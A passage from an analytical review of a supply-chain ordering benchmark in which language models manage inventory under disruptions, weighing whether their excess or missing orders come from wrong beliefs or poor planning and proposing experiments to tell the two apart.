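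Air freight depends even more on judging severity. A flown unit costs $15 and saves $20 if the importer would otherwise have run short, so it pays only when the chance of a shortage is about three in four or higher. In all nine seeds where Sonnet did worse than the floor, it spent more on air freight than the amount by which its total cost exceeded the floor's. About nine in ten of its air orders in those seeds coincided with a real disruption, which Deb and Krishnan take as evidence that it overreacted to real problems. But it may have overestimated how much stock it was about to lose and ordered sensibly given that estimate.

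GPT-5.4 seems to have had the opposite tendency, though this was not clearly a mistake. It mentioned both price spikes and defective units, but never fixed its freight rate in 87% of the seeds with a spike and never ordered an inspection in 63% of those with defects. Fixing the rate after a spike has begun locks in the high price, so it helps only a player who predicts the spike. An inspection costs $40 and catches about 70% of defects. In a delivery of 20 units with 6% defective, it would catch 0.84 defective units on average, saving at most $29 in repairs and lost sales. If only repairs are counted, an inspection pays for itself only in deliveries of at least 64 units. The reference's orders of four or six weeks' demand are usually that large, but a player who orders 20 units every week is right not to inspect.

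The detection measures also ignore false alarms. A model that reported trouble in all six processes every week would detect every disruption with no lag. Grok and DeepSeek had the shortest lags and the highest costs, as we would expect from models that report trouble too readily. Counting their false alarms would test this, but the grading would first have to become more reliable. When a second model graded 100 of the weekly reasons, it agreed with the first grader on the true disruptions in 89% of cases, but on the full list of named problems in only 43%.

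Errors of belief can also produce failure in both directions, so that pattern doesn't prove a control problem either. In Massey and Wu's *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005), people saw coloured balls drawn from a mostly red bin, which might be replaced before any given draw by a mostly blue one. They knew the contents of both bins and the chance of a switch. If the bins are 60% and 40% red and the chance of a switch is 2%, a blue ball on the first draw should raise the probability that the bin has been switched to only 3%. If the bins are 90% and 10% red and the chance of a switch is 10%, the same ball should raise it to 50%.

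People's estimates varied too little between settings like these. They were most likely to overreact when signals were noisy and changes were rare, and to underreact when signals were clear and changes were common. In BayesBench, models also made updates of the wrong size. A model with the same bias as people could buy too much after an ambiguous canal reading and too little during persistent congestion, even if every order made sense given its beliefs.

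The best evidence for a control problem comes from a different simulation, in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026). Four copies of a model ran the four companies in a supply chain, from an overseas factory to a retailer. Warnings gave these agents the true probability that a typhoon would close a port, so they did not have to estimate it. The first warning put the chance at 50%, and an update four days later changed it to 70% or 30%.

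Joo and colleagues compared the agents with a rule that orders enough extra stock at the importer to cover the expected shortage. When the storm headed for the port, chains run by GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 ordered 1.8, 2.4 and 3.3 times as much extra stock as the rule did. GPT-6.1 Terra ordered slightly less than the rule. The warnings raised costs for Opus and Sonnet on all ten demand sequences. The best simple rule, which covered half the expected shortage, saved a little on average.

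A poor grasp of the supply chain might explain this over-ordering, since misjudging the probability can't. Goods took four days to arrive, so only orders the importer placed in the first two days of the warning could get through before the port closed. Sonnet placed 27% of its chain's extra orders in those two days, compared with 51% for Terra, and it ordered still more while the port was shut. Sonnet also gave little or no weight to goods already on their way, the reverse of Sonnet 5's mistake with the trapped units. The prompt included the delays, but the agents may have failed to work out what those delays implied. They ran at a low reasoning setting, and none of them could see the other companies' stock.

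Deb and Krishnan ran each model only once per seed. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) reports that ordering agents make different decisions from run to run even when demand and the state of the supply chain stay the same. Much of that variation should cancel out over 49 seeds, so it is unlikely to explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek, but it could matter for the much smaller gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet. The two games described above may also not be typical, since Sonnet might handle the blocked port quite differently on a second attempt.

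### An experiment that would decide

Deb and Krishnan could test their conclusion by giving the models the information the reference uses, both separately and together. One group of runs would receive the true probabilities, including how long each kind of disruption tends to last. Another would receive the reference's posterior for each process. A third would receive both, because a model can know that the port is almost certainly congested without knowing how long it will stay that way. A control group would receive a table of similar length with no useful information, and every group would play the same seeds several times.

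If the true probabilities alone brought the scores close to 1, the models had mostly lacked information available to the reference. If the posterior raised the scores to that level, the models had been misinterpreting the symptoms. If scores stayed low with both, the problem would be in planning or choosing orders, and Deb and Krishnan's conclusion would be much better supported.

Earlier attempts to supply a model with its beliefs have had mixed results. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) used a game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening for the tiger loses 1 point and indicates the correct location 85% of the time. When GPT-4o was given only the latest sound, or kept its own notes on its beliefs, it opened a door immediately in all 40 games and succeeded in 32.

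Opening a door after one reading loses 6.5 points on average. Two matching readings raise the chance of success to 97%, which makes opening worthwhile. When a program gave GPT-4o the exact posterior, the model listened 1.45 times on average and succeeded in 38 games. The difference of six games could be luck, but the model clearly changed from never listening to listening before it opened a door.

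By contrast, in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, adding beliefs decoded from a model's internal activity to its prompt did not consistently improve its results. The beliefs were good enough to help, since a program that chose the best reply to them would have earned more than the model in about 95% of the repeated two-player games. In those games, at least, much of the loss came from the model's failure to act well on its beliefs.

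STOCKTAKE could also be run with the reverse exchange. Each week, the model would estimate how likely each disruption is and how long it will last, and the reference's planning program would use those estimates to choose the order. Any remaining shortfall against the reference would then come from the model's estimates, as with the hybrid agent in the four-button task.

Deb and Krishnan could run a cheaper check without a language model by giving the reference policy plausible but inaccurate probabilities, like those a player might guess from the prompt. If the policy's skill score fell to about 0.6, GPT-5.4 would already be playing about as well as the policy can with the information in the prompt.
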